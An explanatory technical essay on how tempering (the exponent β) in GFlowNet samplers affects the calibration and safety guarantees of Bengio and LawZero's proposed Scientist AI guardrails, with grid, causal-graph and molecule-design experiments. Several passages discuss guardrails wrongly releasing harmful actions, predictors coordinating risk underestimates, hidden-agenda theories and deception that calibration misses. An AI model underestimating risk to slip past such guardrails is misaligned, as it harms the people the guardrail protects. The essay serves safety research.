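The simplest version of the guarantee assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the theories form a countable list of distinct distributions, and that the true theory is on the list and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory then almost surely becomes the most probable one after finitely many observations and remains so. The limit holds from then on, because the selected theory's posterior is no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and predicted risk is at least as large, so its predicted risk must be at least as high as the true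 one.

This argument depends only on the order of the posterior probabilities, which does not change when they are raised to a positive power β. The guarantee therefore holds for every positive β, from the same observation onwards. It offers limited reassurance, because once the true theory is the most probable one, a guardrail could simply use its prediction. Caution is most valuable earlier, when the true theory may still be less probable than others, and users cannot tell from the theorem when that period has ended.

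Before then, β can change the answer. Suppose the first two theories predict a 2% chance of harm instead of none. At β = 1 the products are 0.012, 0.006 and 0.1, so the method selects theory 3 and the limit is 100%. At β = 4 they are about 0.019, 0.001 and 0.0007, so it selects theory 1 and the limit is 2%, even though the action is certain to cause harm if theory 3 is true. The switch happens at β ≈ 2.2.

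Observations of an agent acting over time are usually not independent, and the true theory may then never come to dominate. Bengio and colleagues also give limits for this case that hold only with some probability. A higher probability generally means a looser limit.

The actual posterior values matter here because they let a guardrail limit the chance of discarding the true theory. By a standard result, if the data come from the true theory, the chance that its posterior has fallen below a fraction δ of its prior is at most δ. A true theory with a prior of 20% therefore has at least a 95% chance of still having a posterior of 1% or more at any given time. A guardrail could discard every theory below 1% and use the highest risk predicted by the rest, with at most a 5% chance of having discarded the true theory. In the example, theory 3 has a posterior of 10%, so the guardrail keeps it. At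 β = 4, its tempered weight would be 0.07%, so the guardrail would discard it, and the 5% bound would no longer apply.

The bound thus relies more on posterior values than on posterior samples. Choosing between theories in the product rule requires only prior times likelihood, because the partition function Z cancels. A cut-off such as 1% requires normalized probabilities, and therefore Z at β = 1. Samples only supply candidates, so a sampler at high β could work if it found the cautious theory and the system then scored that theory with untempered values. Finding it could be hard, since the table shows an average of 1,378 draws at β = 4. A high β does more harm when the system averages over samples, because the sampling frequencies are then the weights.

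Bengio and colleagues leave much of the practical work open, including how to obtain data about harm and how to deal with errors in the estimated posterior. They note that if the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories closest to it, but those theories could be wrong about the harm in question.

### LawZero's current training target

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop Scientist AI. A later LawZero paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a Predictor that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. The paper explicitly requires a training objective that is zero only when every answer equals the exact Bayesian posterior, so an objective minimized by the tempered distribution at β = 2 would not qualify. It does not prescribe a particular loss,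 and it mentions GFlowNets only in citations of earlier work.

LawZero's 2026 design also changes the training data. A system that predicts text perfectly is calibrated about what people write, which can differ from what is true. The design therefore converts most sources into records such as "this author claimed X on this date" and treats the truth of X as a hidden variable. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs can enter as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion must achieve but do not provide a finished algorithm.

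A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that may help to answer a question, and the Predictor decides how probable they are. In the three-theory example, the Explainer might propose the statement "theory 3 is true". The Predictor gives it a probability of 10%, and the estimated risk is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 10%

If the Predictor's probabilities are consistent with one another, this result does not depend on how often the Explainer makes the proposal. Sharpening the Explainer could make it miss theory 3, but would not by itself reduce the 10% to 0.07%. In the 2025 design, by contrast, a theory's weight is how often the generator produces it. In the newer design, calibration depends mainly on the Predictor, although the Predictor would get less training on hazards that the Explainer rarely proposes.

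The Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model. The long-term plan in 2025 was also to train from scratch on the Bayesian objective, to avoid the tendencies that come from imitating people. The short-term plan was to fine-tune an existing frontier model as a guardrail. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning as a possible experiment that could provide evidence about the approach.

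They also define a kind of overconfidence that should become rare with training. For a tolerance ρ, an answer fails if it is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the exact posterior is more than ρ away from that end. With a tolerance of 5%, the three-theory example already fails at β = 2, because the answer is 2.2% and the exact posterior is 10%. The 1% veto still works at that setting, so a decision can be correct even when the probability is badly miscalibrated.

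To prove that such failures become rare, they assume that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will receive. They do not prove this convergence, and the paper contains no experiments with a trained Predictor. LawZero is clearly committed to the untempered posterior as the target, but does not yet have evidence that a large network can reach it.

The new guardrail measures risk by how much releasing an answer, rather than withholding it, increases the log-odds of harm. Tempering affects this measure in much the same way. Suppose all three theories put the probability of harm at 0.1% if the system withholds its answer. If the system releases it, the first two still put the probability at 0.1%, but the third predicts certain harm. The increase in log-odds is 4.7 at β = 1, 3.1 at β = 2 and 0.5 at β = 4. A guardrail with a threshold of 1 would therefore withhold the answer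 at β = 1 and β = 2 but release it at β = 4.

### Safety properties with other foundations

Much of the case for a Scientist AI concerns goals rather than probabilities. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a system is dangerous in the relevant way only if it combines intelligence, the ability to act and the pursuit of goals. Whatever the value of β, their system outputs only probabilities, keeps no memory between questions, and gets no reward for changing the world, because it is trained on a fixed set of observations and simulated examples.

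The same is true of their requirement that each question have a single correct answer. They worry that if several answers were equally good under the training objective, a hidden process could choose among them to influence events. The tempered distribution is also unique at any finite β, so it leaves no such choice, even though its answers are miscalibrated.

The 2026 paper formally defines having no stake in outcomes as consequence-invariance. Some rearrangements of possible futures leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answers about futures rearranged in any such way as about the originals, so it cannot favour one of two futures that differ only by such a rearrangement. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this property. They also note that poorly calibrated predictors can have it, including one that gives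 the same answer to every question.

A tempered posterior over theories has this symmetry too. The rearrangements affect only future events, not the theories, so changing the theories' weights does not break the symmetry. A system at β = 8 could therefore be indifferent to the consequences of its answers and still report a 10% risk as 0.00006%.

| Property | Does it survive β above 1? |
|---|---|
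| Risk estimates match the posterior | No, except in special cases such as equally weighted theories |
| Less probable theories remain in view | They keep some weight, but samples may almost never include them |
| More computation brings answers closer to the posterior | No |
| No memory between questions | Yes |
| No training reward for effects on the world | Yes |
| One correct answer per question under the objective | Yes, for finite β |

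Plans are a partial exception to this separation. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that if users ask for plans of action, sampling highly probable plans might resemble reward maximization and bring back some of its dangers. Raising β would increase the resemblance by concentrating samples on the most probable plans. A fixed training set does not remove this risk, because it comes from how people use the system.

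Calibration also matters to the central theorem of the 2026 paper, even though the theorem is about hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with its own guardrail in place, deploying it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among randomly initialized networks, and C is an upper limit on how much training multiplies that share. The proof is short if we assume C is finite. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and neither can be computed directly in practice.

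They argue that R is small because a serious harm would usually require many separate underestimates of risk that all serve the same outcome. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which would take 10,000 such errors. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

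A tempered target would coordinate underestimates of risk without any hidden goal, because a single setting, β, would lower the estimated risk on every question where a clear minority of the posterior predicts harm. Predictors with almost no loss would all closely resemble the tempered target. If that target allowed dangerous actions, nearly all of these predictors would be dangerous, R would be close to 1, and the bound would offer no protection. The safety argument, like the accuracy argument, therefore requires the objective to reach its minimum at the exact posterior.

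### Objections that bear on calibration

Bengio and his co-authors raise the objection to their own proposal that an approximate posterior can't be trusted, because exact Bayesian inference is intractable and the data are finite. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees apply only in the limit of more data and computation. Until then, the system should use safety margins and decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. For example, if the estimate is never off by more than two percentage points, a guardrail with a 5% limit can block everything estimated above 3%. This reply is reasonable as long as developers can estimate the error. With β = 4 in the three-theory example, the margin would have to be almost ten percentage points, and a low training loss would not reveal this.

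Another objection is that the hidden truth variables may come to represent how widely a claim is repeated rather than whether it is true, because most training data outside mathematics and formal science record what people said. LawZero replies that the Explainer must always include the truth of a claim among the possible reasons someone made it. A single fact can explain many reports from different people, which should favour explanations based on facts. Bengio and colleagues treat this as an assumption to be tested, for instance by comparing the system's answers to paraphrases and to pairs of contradictory statements. If the assumption is wrong, setting β to 1 will not help, because the posterior will describe the wrong variable.

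A model's answers may also not reflect what it has learned internally, a problem that AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that calibration alone does not rule out deception, since a system can be calibrated about text that contains lies. To address this, the 2026 design expresses its reasoning steps as explicit statements, each with a probability that must be consistent with the others. The 2026 paper describes this as only a partial solution, because a network could still hold information that it never states.

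Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose announcing a probability q that a bank will fail makes the actual probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Announcing 10% then produces a risk of 18%, and only an announcement of 50% matches the resulting risk. Bengio and colleagues propose that the Predictor model each announcement as an action with effects, and that separate code look for an announcement that remains correct once people have heard it. When several announcements would be correct, that code chooses one by explicit criteria that people can audit. This keeps the choice out of the trained network, but calibration alone does not determine which self-fulfilling forecast to publish.

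A higher β might seem to help with the objection that the posterior could include theories with hidden agendas, which explain the data but also contain instructions to pursue some goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such instructions make a theory longer. Ten extra bits reduce its prior by a factor of 1,024, and elaborate goals would probably need many more. They add that planning would use up computation the theory needs for accurate predictions, and call for more research on the threat.

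Raising β from 1 to 4 increases the penalty for ten extra bits from a factor of 1,024 to about a trillion. But the increase is the same for an honest theory that needs ten more bits than an equally accurate rival. If a theory with a hidden agenda explained the data well enough to reach a posterior of 60%, like theory 1 in the example, tempering would raise its weight to 94%.

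## Experiments in which the true distribution is known

The safety argument depends on a sampler that reaches the untempered posterior. Researchers can directly check whether a sampler does this only when the problem is small enough to compute the exact distribution.

### A grid with sixteen peaks

Bengio and colleagues ran such a test in the first GFlowNet paper, on a four-dimensional grid with eight positions per side, or 4,096 cells. Construction starts in one corner. Each step either increases one coordinate by 1 or ends construction, and the final cell is the finished object. Many paths lead to the same cell, so a method that counts paths instead of objects would fail.

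Every cell has a small base reward, R₀. A block of cells near each of the 16 corners receives an extra 0.5, and one cell inside each block receives a further 2. These 16 cells are the modes. The researchers set R₀ to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. A lower value makes the task harder, because a sampler has to cross a wider gap in reward to get from one corner to another. With the coordinates scaled so that the grid is symmetric, the correct distribution at the two extremes is:

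| Cells | Number | Share of samples, R₀ = 0.1 | Share of samples, R₀ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 16 | 7.3% | 24.4% |
| Rest of the corner blocks | 240 | 25.3% | 73.3% |
| All other cells | 3,840 | 67.4% | 2.3% |

The researchers measured what they call the L1 error, the average absolute difference between how often each cell was sampled and its correct probability. The GFlowNet reached a low error at all three settings. Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes moves between neighbouring cells and accepts or rejects each one according to the rewards, needed exponentially more samples to reach the same error. On a smaller grid with 64 cells, 30,000 samples from a trained GFlowNet matched the target distribution almost perfectly.

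Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic, did worse than the GFlowNet. PPO found all 16 modes, but it took longer and needed a much stronger entropy bonus than usual. Soft Actor-Critic found at most 10. Neither algorithm had the correction for multiple paths that Tiapkin and colleagues later derived, so these results do not show that entropy-regularized methods cannot sample correctly.

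All of these grid runs used the reward as given, so β = 1, and the researchers did not measure the error at other exponents. The training loss rose as R₀ fell, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of outputting logarithms of very small numbers accurately and to how rarely low-reward cells then appear in training. This gives only a hint of how accuracy would change with β, because lowering R₀ and raising β sharpen the target differently. Lowering R₀ raises the ratio of a peak's reward to the base reward from 26 to about 2,500, but it raises the ratio between a peak and the block around it only from 4.3 to 5.0. Setting β = 4 at R₀ = 0.1 would raise that second ratio to about 350.

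### What each accuracy measure misses

A sampler can score well on one measure and badly on another. The table shows five measures for the three pairs of blocks with rewards 4, 2 and 1. The correct target is β = 1. One faulty sampler matches β = 0.5 exactly, and the other matches β = 4 exactly.

| Measure | Correct sampler | Too flat (β = 0.5) | Too sharp (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
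| Correlation of log-probability with log-reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of log-probability against log-reward | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Mean reward as a share of the target's, capped at 100% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Average distance within pairs of objects | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is the most directly relevant measure for a safety argument because it limits the error in any claim's probability. However, estimating it accurately by counting samples takes many draws, and even a perfect sampler appears to have an error. With 30,000 draws, chance alone produces a distance of up to about 0.02 on the 64-cell grid, but about 0.14 on the 4,096-cell grid at R₀ = 0.1. The L1 error in the grid experiment is an average over 4,096 cells, so it can never exceed 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, and even a poor sampler can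 have a tiny value.

On logarithmic scales, an error in the exponent changes the slope of predicted flow against reward but not the correlation, and both can be computed from the same data. In their molecule experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a model at β = 10 and compared the flow it predicted for each molecule with the tempered reward. The slope was 0.58 and the correlation 0.69, whereas a perfect model would have 1 for both. A slope of 0.58 means that predicted flow rose with the raw reward roughly as if the exponent were 5.8. The researchers suggest that the model underestimated high rewards because they rarely came up in training. So a trained network's effective exponent can differ from the one the developer set.

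The capped mean reward, which some GFlowNet papers call "accuracy", detects samplers that are too flat but misses those that are too sharp, because sharpening always raises the mean. Counting modes has the same bias. On the grid at R₀ = 0.1, a perfect sampler at β = 1 would need about 740 draws on average to visit all 16 peaks. A perfect sampler at β = 4 would need about 56, so a benchmark that rewards finding modes quickly would rank it higher, even though its total variation distance from the β = 1 target is 0.89.

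The last row of the table is a simple case of a test called flow consistency in subgraphs. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) presents the test. It picks a small set of objects, rescales the model's probabilities and the rewards so that each sum to 1 within the set, and measures the distance between them, then averages this distance over many sets. The test doesn't require Z, because rescaling the rewards cancels it. For AA and BB, the correct split is 80% to 20%, while the sampler at β = 4 gives 99.6% to 0.4%.

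On two tasks where total variation distance could also be computed, the test's ranking of models agreed closely with the ranking by that distance. The rank correlation was 0.99 for generating sets and 0.90 for generating sequences, and the test ran up to a thousand times faster. Its result still depends on which objects enter each batch, and in practice da Silva and colleagues take these from paths drawn by a fixed policy. If a region should have 10% of the probability but the policy reaches it once in 10,000 draws, only about one in 600 batches of 16 would include it, and the error would barely change the average.

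### Wrong samplers with good scores

Da Silva and colleagues also show that popular metrics can rate a method that is certain to sample the wrong distribution above a correct one. They studied FL and LED, two GFlowNet variants that speed up training by assigning part of the reward to intermediate steps. A correct implementation must force the flow into each finished object to equal its reward. Without this constraint, a model with zero loss samples objects in proportion to the reward times another learned quantity, which can take almost any value.

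The researchers trained the unconstrained variants and compared them with ordinary trajectory balance on sets and on bags, which are sets that allow repeats. The unconstrained variants found more modes during training and higher average rewards among their top 100 objects. Their scores on the capped mean reward were also perfect:

| Task | LED, unconstrained | FL, unconstrained | Trajectory balance |
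|---|---|---|---|
| Sets | 100% | 100% | 93.7% |
| Bags | 100% | 100% | 81.4% |
| DNA sequences | 100% | not tested | 97.0% |

On sets and bags, the subgraph test gave the opposite result. Of the three methods, only trajectory balance had learned the target. Da Silva and colleagues believe some experiments in the original FL and LED papers omitted the constraint. If so, part of the reported improvement came from changing the distribution, much as raising β would, rather than from learning the intended one faster.

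The network itself can also cause failure. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node from its neighbours. Some nodes in different positions receive identical descriptions, so the network must give equal probability to the steps that involve them. If one such step leads to a graph with reward 4 and another to a graph with reward 8, the network cannot produce the required 1:2 ratio. Da Silva and colleagues built four examples with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. The standard network split its samples evenly, and its error stayed at 0.4 throughout training. A modified network, which also received as input the graphs that each step would produce, learned the correct split.

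This qualifies the claim that a Scientist AI would approach the posterior as its computing power grows, because more training cannot remove an error that the architecture makes unavoidable. In this example the training loss could never reach zero, which would give a careful developer some warning. In a large problem, though, it would be hard to tell whether a nonzero loss came from the architecture or from incomplete training.

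### Causal graphs and evolutionary trees

The researchers invented the rewards for the grid experiments. Bayesian problems, where only β = 1 is correct, are closer to what a Scientist AI would do. In one such problem, causal discovery, the hypotheses are graphs whose arrows never form a loop. There are 25 of these graphs on three variables and 29,281 on five, so a computer can score every one and compute the exact posterior. On ten variables there are about 4 × 10^18, too many for this exact check.

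The loss in *Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022) requires every state to have a real chance of appearing in training, which also becomes harder to ensure at about the same point. A training run can visit all 29,281 graphs many times, but it can visit only a tiny fraction of 4 × 10^18, so the network has to generalize to the rest from the graphs it was trained on.

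The number of possible evolutionary trees grows just as quickly. For 10 species, there are about 34 million rooted trees with two branches at every fork, and for 20 species there are about 8 × 10^21. Da Silva and colleagues tracked total variation distance during training on four benchmark tasks, one of which was to infer such trees. They tested a new version of the detailed balance loss that gives less weight to early construction steps, which would otherwise dominate the loss on some tasks. The new version converged faster than the standard one on trees and sets, and about equally fast on sequences and the grid.

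The distance for trees was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 over most of the plotted range. A distance of 0.2 means that the probability of at least one claim about the tree is wrong by 20 percentage points. In the three-theory example, an error half that size could hide the theory that predicts harm. These runs compared the speed of different losses, so they do not show how accurate longer training could be. They also did not compare exponents.

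### How much accuracy a small loss guarantees

Outside these small problems, developers can see the training loss but not the sampling error. Two 2026 papers ask what the first implies about the second. Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, prove that if the trajectory balance loss is at most c² on every path, then

total variation distance ≤ 1 − exp(−2c)

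A loss of at most 0.01 on every path therefore guarantees a distance of at most 18%. To guarantee that no claim's probability is off by more than one percentage point, the loss must stay below about 0.000025 on every path.

For losses that apply to single states or steps, small errors can add up along a path, so the exponent also includes the length of the longest path. On the four-dimensional grid, that path has 28 moves. Even with a loss of only 0.001 at every state, about what Bengio and colleagues report for a typical trained model, the bound would allow a distance of more than 80%. The GFlowNet was far more accurate. Such a bound can rule out large errors only when training has gone extremely well.

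Nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues also give a statistical version. A tester draws some paths from the model and others by picking an object from the true distribution and walking backwards to the start. If the tester draws 1,000 of each and finds no loss above 0.0025, the total variation distance is at most about 11%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of objects, which makes the test attractive for large problems. But the second group of paths requires drawing from the true distribution, which is the problem the GFlowNet was supposed to solve. A tester can instead restrict the check to a known subset of objects, but the guarantee then covers only the proportions within that subset, and the check would not reveal a missing theory outside it.

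*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* works with the average loss, which is easier to estimate than the maximum. It bounds the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the samples and the target. For trajectory balance, the bound is at most

2 × √(2 × coverage ratio × average loss)

The coverage ratio compares two distributions over paths. The first describes where the model and the target disagree, and the second describes how often training visits each path. The ratio is the largest factor by which any path is more common in the first than in the second. An average loss of 0.0001 gives a bound of 0.03 if the ratio is 1, but a bound of 2.8, which is practically no guarantee, if the ratio is 10,000.

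Under further assumptions, the paper proves that the expected error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so 100 times as many steps reduce it tenfold. The error stops shrinking at a level that depends on how well the network can represent the required flows. That level is zero for a table with a separate entry for every flow, which is feasible only in small problems. No one has tested whether large neural networks meet the assumptions about coverage and smooth training.

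### Missed modes, and why sharp targets are harder

A missing mode can produce a very large loss or no measured loss, depending on whether training has found it. Lei and colleagues consider a trained model that matches the reward of every object in a tree, then raise the reward of one neglected object to the level of the others. Suppose there are a million objects and this one's reward rises from 0.001 to 1. The total variation distance is about one in a million, but the loss on the path to that object is (log 0.001)², or about 48. The object adds nothing to the measured loss until training finds it, and then the large loss can disturb what the network has already learned.

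Because β multiplies differences in log-reward, the squared loss from a newly discovered mode grows with β². At β = 4, the loss in the example would be about 760 instead of 48. A high β makes high-reward objects more common in the target distribution, but it also makes the transition to that target more abrupt.

Setting β to 1 makes the posterior the correct target, but learning it can present the same difficulty. In the earlier example with 100 observations, the likelihood of the better hypothesis was about 130,000 times that of the other. A model that treated the two as equal would have a log-ratio error of about 11.8, and so a loss near 140. The network has to learn the final ratio between probabilities, whether it comes from a designer's exponent or from a large amount of data. Trouble at high β therefore suggests that posteriors based on a lot of data may also be hard to learn.

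Lei and colleagues reduce these jumps by adding an artificial reference flow to both sides of the balance condition. Suppose the model sends 0.001 litres down a path that should carry 1 litre. The unmodified loss is about 48. Adding 1 litre to both sides makes the comparison 1.001 against 2, which lowers the loss to about 0.5. The correct solution stays the same because equal amounts remain equal. But a given small loss now allows a larger error in the original flow, so training is more stable but the guarantee is weaker.

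*Avoid What You Know* uses an identity that can help locate such errors. Multiplying the model's estimate of Z by its probability of building an object gives the reward that the model's behaviour implies. Developers can estimate this reward by sampling several paths backwards from the object, averaging the ratio of forward to backward probability across them, and multiplying by the estimate of Z. For AB in the correctly trained example, both paths give 2, which is its true reward. If the model built AB too rarely, the result would be lower. This check works for any object a developer specifies, including one the model almost never generates, but it can't identify which objects to check.

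### From thousands of objects to trillions

The cost of learning an accurate distribution grows with the number of states, at least in the available theory. Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derives an upper bound on the training samples needed to reach a total variation distance of ε. It is proportional to

number of states × longest path × log(number of states) / ε²

apart from a small adjustment for the required confidence. Halving the permitted error quadruples the bound. Going from the 4,096 cells of the grid to the 10^16 states of the first molecule task multiplies it by more than two trillion.

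Real networks may need far fewer samples, because they can apply what they learn about one state to similar ones. Yu's analysis captures little of this advantage, because it treats the flows as unknowns in a system of equations and assumes that training keeps visiting every state. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* points out that the losses in the analysis also differ from the squared logarithms that developers normally use. The formula is a good reason not to assume that the results of the small experiments extend to larger problems, but it is a weaker guide to how many samples training will need.

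Yu also finds, in a result on missed modes, that the number of samples trajectory balance needs grows with the largest ratio of a path's target probability to its probability in training. If a path should have a probability of 10% but training visits it 0.01% of the time, its ratio is 1,000. Errors can also compound along a path, so objects that take many steps to build are harder to learn accurately.

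*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (2025) also finds theoretically that larger state spaces make it harder for a GFlowNet to generalize. It proposes training several GFlowNets on smaller parts of the network and using another to divide the flow among them. In experiments on synthetic and real problems, this covered more modes and matched the target better than training a single model. The gain shows that some of the difficulty comes from the training method, so the limits of current models may not be permanent.

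Large datasets can also increase the computation needed for training, because each evaluation of a posterior's reward may require a pass through all the observations, as da Silva, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) point out in *Embarrassingly Parallel GFlowNets*. They train separate models on separate parts of the data and combine them into a sampler for the product of their distributions. The prior must count only once for that product to equal the posterior. If ten models each used the full prior, the combined distribution would raise it to the tenth power, even though every model had been trained at β = 1.

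The grid result is good evidence that a GFlowNet can learn an untempered distribution over a few thousand objects. A Scientist AI would have to sample from a much larger space. Even 100 bits can encode about 10^30 theories, so nobody could compare its samples with the exact distribution. A low loss would be reassuring only if training had covered the theories that matter.

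## Experiments in molecule and sequence design

Design spaces are too large to compare a sampler with its exact target distribution, so researchers judge GFlowNets by the rewards and diversity of the objects they generate. If GFlowNets need a high β to perform well, these experiments should show it.

### The exponents that researchers use

Several papers share the molecule task from the first GFlowNet paper, in which a model joins up to eight chemical blocks into a molecule that should bind to the enzyme soluble epoxide hydrolase (sEH). Bengio and colleagues set β to 10 for their main model. In *SynFlowNet*, Cretu, Harris and colleagues (2024) kept the same scoring network but built molecules through simulated reactions between purchasable ingredients, to improve the odds that chemists could make them. They used β = 32 for this model and, after tuning, β = 64 for the older block-based model,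 which they retrained for comparison.

In *Compositional Flows for 3D Molecule and Synthesis Pathway Co-design*, Shen, Seo and colleagues (2025) also predict how the growing molecule sits in the protein's binding pocket. Their model, 3DSynthFlow, draws its exponent from a range that goes up to 64. *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (2026) uses lower exponents of 4 for the sEH task, 2 for 120-bit strings and 1 for choosing sets of elements. The trajectory balance experiment on antimicrobial proteins used 3.

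| Work and task | Reward scale | β | Reward reached | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, sEH | mostly 0 to 10, then divided by 8 | 10 | 8.17 before division (best 1,000) | 0.56 |
| *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, sEH baseline | mostly 0 to 10 | 4 | 6.70 (best 1,000) | 0.40 |
| Cretu and colleagues, sEH from blocks | divided by 8 | 64 | 0.77 (random samples) | 0.83 |
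| Cretu and colleagues, sEH from reactions | divided by 8 | 32 | 0.92 (random samples) | 0.79 |
| Shen and colleagues, 100 protein pockets | learned docking score | 48 to 64 | −9.38 kcal/mol (all samples) | 0.66 |
| Trajectory balance, antimicrobial proteins | probability, 0 to 1 | 3 | 0.85 (best 100) | 18.35 edits |

For molecules, diversity is the average Tanimoto distance between pairs. This distance is 0 when two molecules share all their recorded structural features and 1 when they share none. For proteins, diversity is the average number of edits needed to turn one sequence into another. A more negative docking score means stronger predicted binding.

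Experiments on binding scores normally use high exponents. In the sEH task, the experiment with the lowest exponent also had the lowest average reward among its best 1,000 molecules. Bengio and colleagues' best 1,000 averaged 7.98 after 100,000 samples at β = 10, while the 2026 baseline's best 1,000 averaged 6.70 after 200,000 samples at β = 4. But the two experiments used different losses and training settings, so β may explain only part of the gap.

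A higher exponent does not guarantee a higher reward. The block-based model at β = 64 averaged 0.77, well below the reaction-based model at β = 32. Cretu and colleagues suggest that the block-based model searched less efficiently because its space was about ten orders of magnitude larger.

### Why the same β means different things

The exponent β acts on the ratio between two rewards, so exponents from different papers are comparable only if the reward ratios are too. The ratios are comparable on the sEH task because the papers use the same scoring network, and dividing every score by 8 doesn't change the ratios. The table gives the odds of sampling a molecule with a score of 8 under each exponent.

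| β | Against a score of 4 | Against a score of 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion to 1 | 29 to 1 |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10^19 to 1 | 848 to 1 |

Even at β = 10, the target only mildly prefers an excellent molecule to one that scores 10% lower.

The set task's reward is much sharper than the sEH task's, even without an exponent. Each element has an energy between −1 and 1, and the reward of a set is the product of exp(−energy) over its elements. A medium-sized set has 60 elements, so its reward is 1 if their energies average zero. The 2026 paper counts a set as a success if its reward exceeds 700,000, which requires an average energy of about −0.22. At β = 1, a set at this threshold is 700,000 times as likely to be sampled as one whose energies average zero. The sEH task would need β ≈ 19 to make a molecule that scores 8 that much more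 likely than one that scores 4. How often good objects are sampled also depends on how many poor ones there are, as in the earlier example with a million poor objects.

The way several goals are combined also changes the reward ratio between molecules. Cretu and colleagues multiply the scores for binding and ease of synthesis. In a separate benchmark, Shen and colleagues use a weighted sum of docking and drug-likeness scores. They take this approach from multi-objective GFlowNets, which receive the weights as inputs so that one model can handle many trade-offs. Suppose two molecules both have a drug-likeness of 0.6, but the first has a normalized docking score of 1 and the second 0.5. Multiplying the scores gives a reward ratio of 2, while adding them with equal weights gives 0.8/0.55, or about 1.45. At β = 32, the odds of sampling the first molecule over the second are 4.3 billion to 1 with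 multiplication and about 160,000 to 1 with addition.

The exponents reported for reinforcement learning baselines are even harder to compare. Cretu and colleagues trained an entropy-regularized agent with soft Q-learning on the same reaction steps as SynFlowNet. They lowered β from SynFlowNet's 32 to 4 or 2, which by itself would flatten the distribution, but they also set the agent's temperature to 0.01, which multiplies every difference in log-odds by 100. If the return is R^2, a molecule with a reward of 0.9 is about 24 million times as likely as one with a reward of 0.8, compared with 43 times under SynFlowNet's target. The agent's ratio is higher still if the return is R^4 or the logarithm of either reward.

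The agent's sEH molecules had a diversity of 0.42, compared with 0.79 for SynFlowNet. This is weak evidence about the two training methods because the agent's target distribution was much more concentrated. The same caution applies to the PPO baseline in the first GFlowNet paper. Its β was 4, but its entropy coefficient was one millionth, compared with 0.5 on the grid, so it was close to a pure reward maximizer.

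### Changing β and nothing else

The set experiments come closest to a controlled test because they cover three exponents on the same task. The main results use β = 1, and the 2026 paper also reran the standard losses at reward temperatures of 0.5 and 2 (β = 2 and β = 0.5) as a check on its own method.

| β | Successful small sets, trajectory balance (maximum 90) | Successful large sets, detailed balance | Average reward of the best 1,000 large sets, detailed balance |
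|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 4,368 |
| 1 | 23.2 | 0 | 58,087 |
| 2 | 86.6 | 35.4 | 438,000 |

The paper counts each successful set as a mode, even if two sets differ by a single element. Raising β therefore increases the number of modes found, because it moves samples above the threshold. The number falls only once β is high enough to start excluding successful sets.

Higher exponents did not obviously damage training here. The rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the rewards stayed at 0.999 for trajectory balance on small sets. For detailed balance on large sets, it rose from 0.96 at β = 0.5 to 0.99 at β = 2. For the forward-looking (FL) version of detailed balance, however, it fell on large sets from 0.90 at β = 1 to 0.80 at β = 2. This is one of the FL variants that da Silva and colleagues found could learn the wrong distribution. A wrong exponent would not show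 up in these correlations.

The zeros at β = 1 may largely reflect the target distribution rather than sampling failures, because counting modes favours samplers that are sharper than the target, as on the grid.

On protein pockets, Shen and colleagues found a clear trade-off between predicted binding and diversity:

| Range of β | Average docking score (kcal/mol) | Diversity | Molecules with a synthesis route found |
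|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 64 | −9.00 | 0.79 | 55.0% |
| 32 to 64 | −9.16 | 0.76 | 56.6% |
| 48 to 64 | −9.38 | 0.66 | 62.2% |

Moving from the first range to the second reduces diversity only slightly, but the last step reduces it by 0.10 for a further gain of 0.22 kcal/mol. The exponent also affects the paper's main comparison. In the lowest range, 3DSynthFlow beat RxnFlow, an earlier reaction-based GFlowNet, by 0.15 kcal/mol, and moving to the highest range added another 0.38 kcal/mol.

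Other design choices can have larger effects than these. In the bit-string task, the model searches for 60 hidden target strings, and the 2026 paper kept β at 2 throughout. The trajectory balance baseline produced close matches for an average of 58.8 targets when it wrote eight bits at a time, but for only 12.2 when it wrote two.

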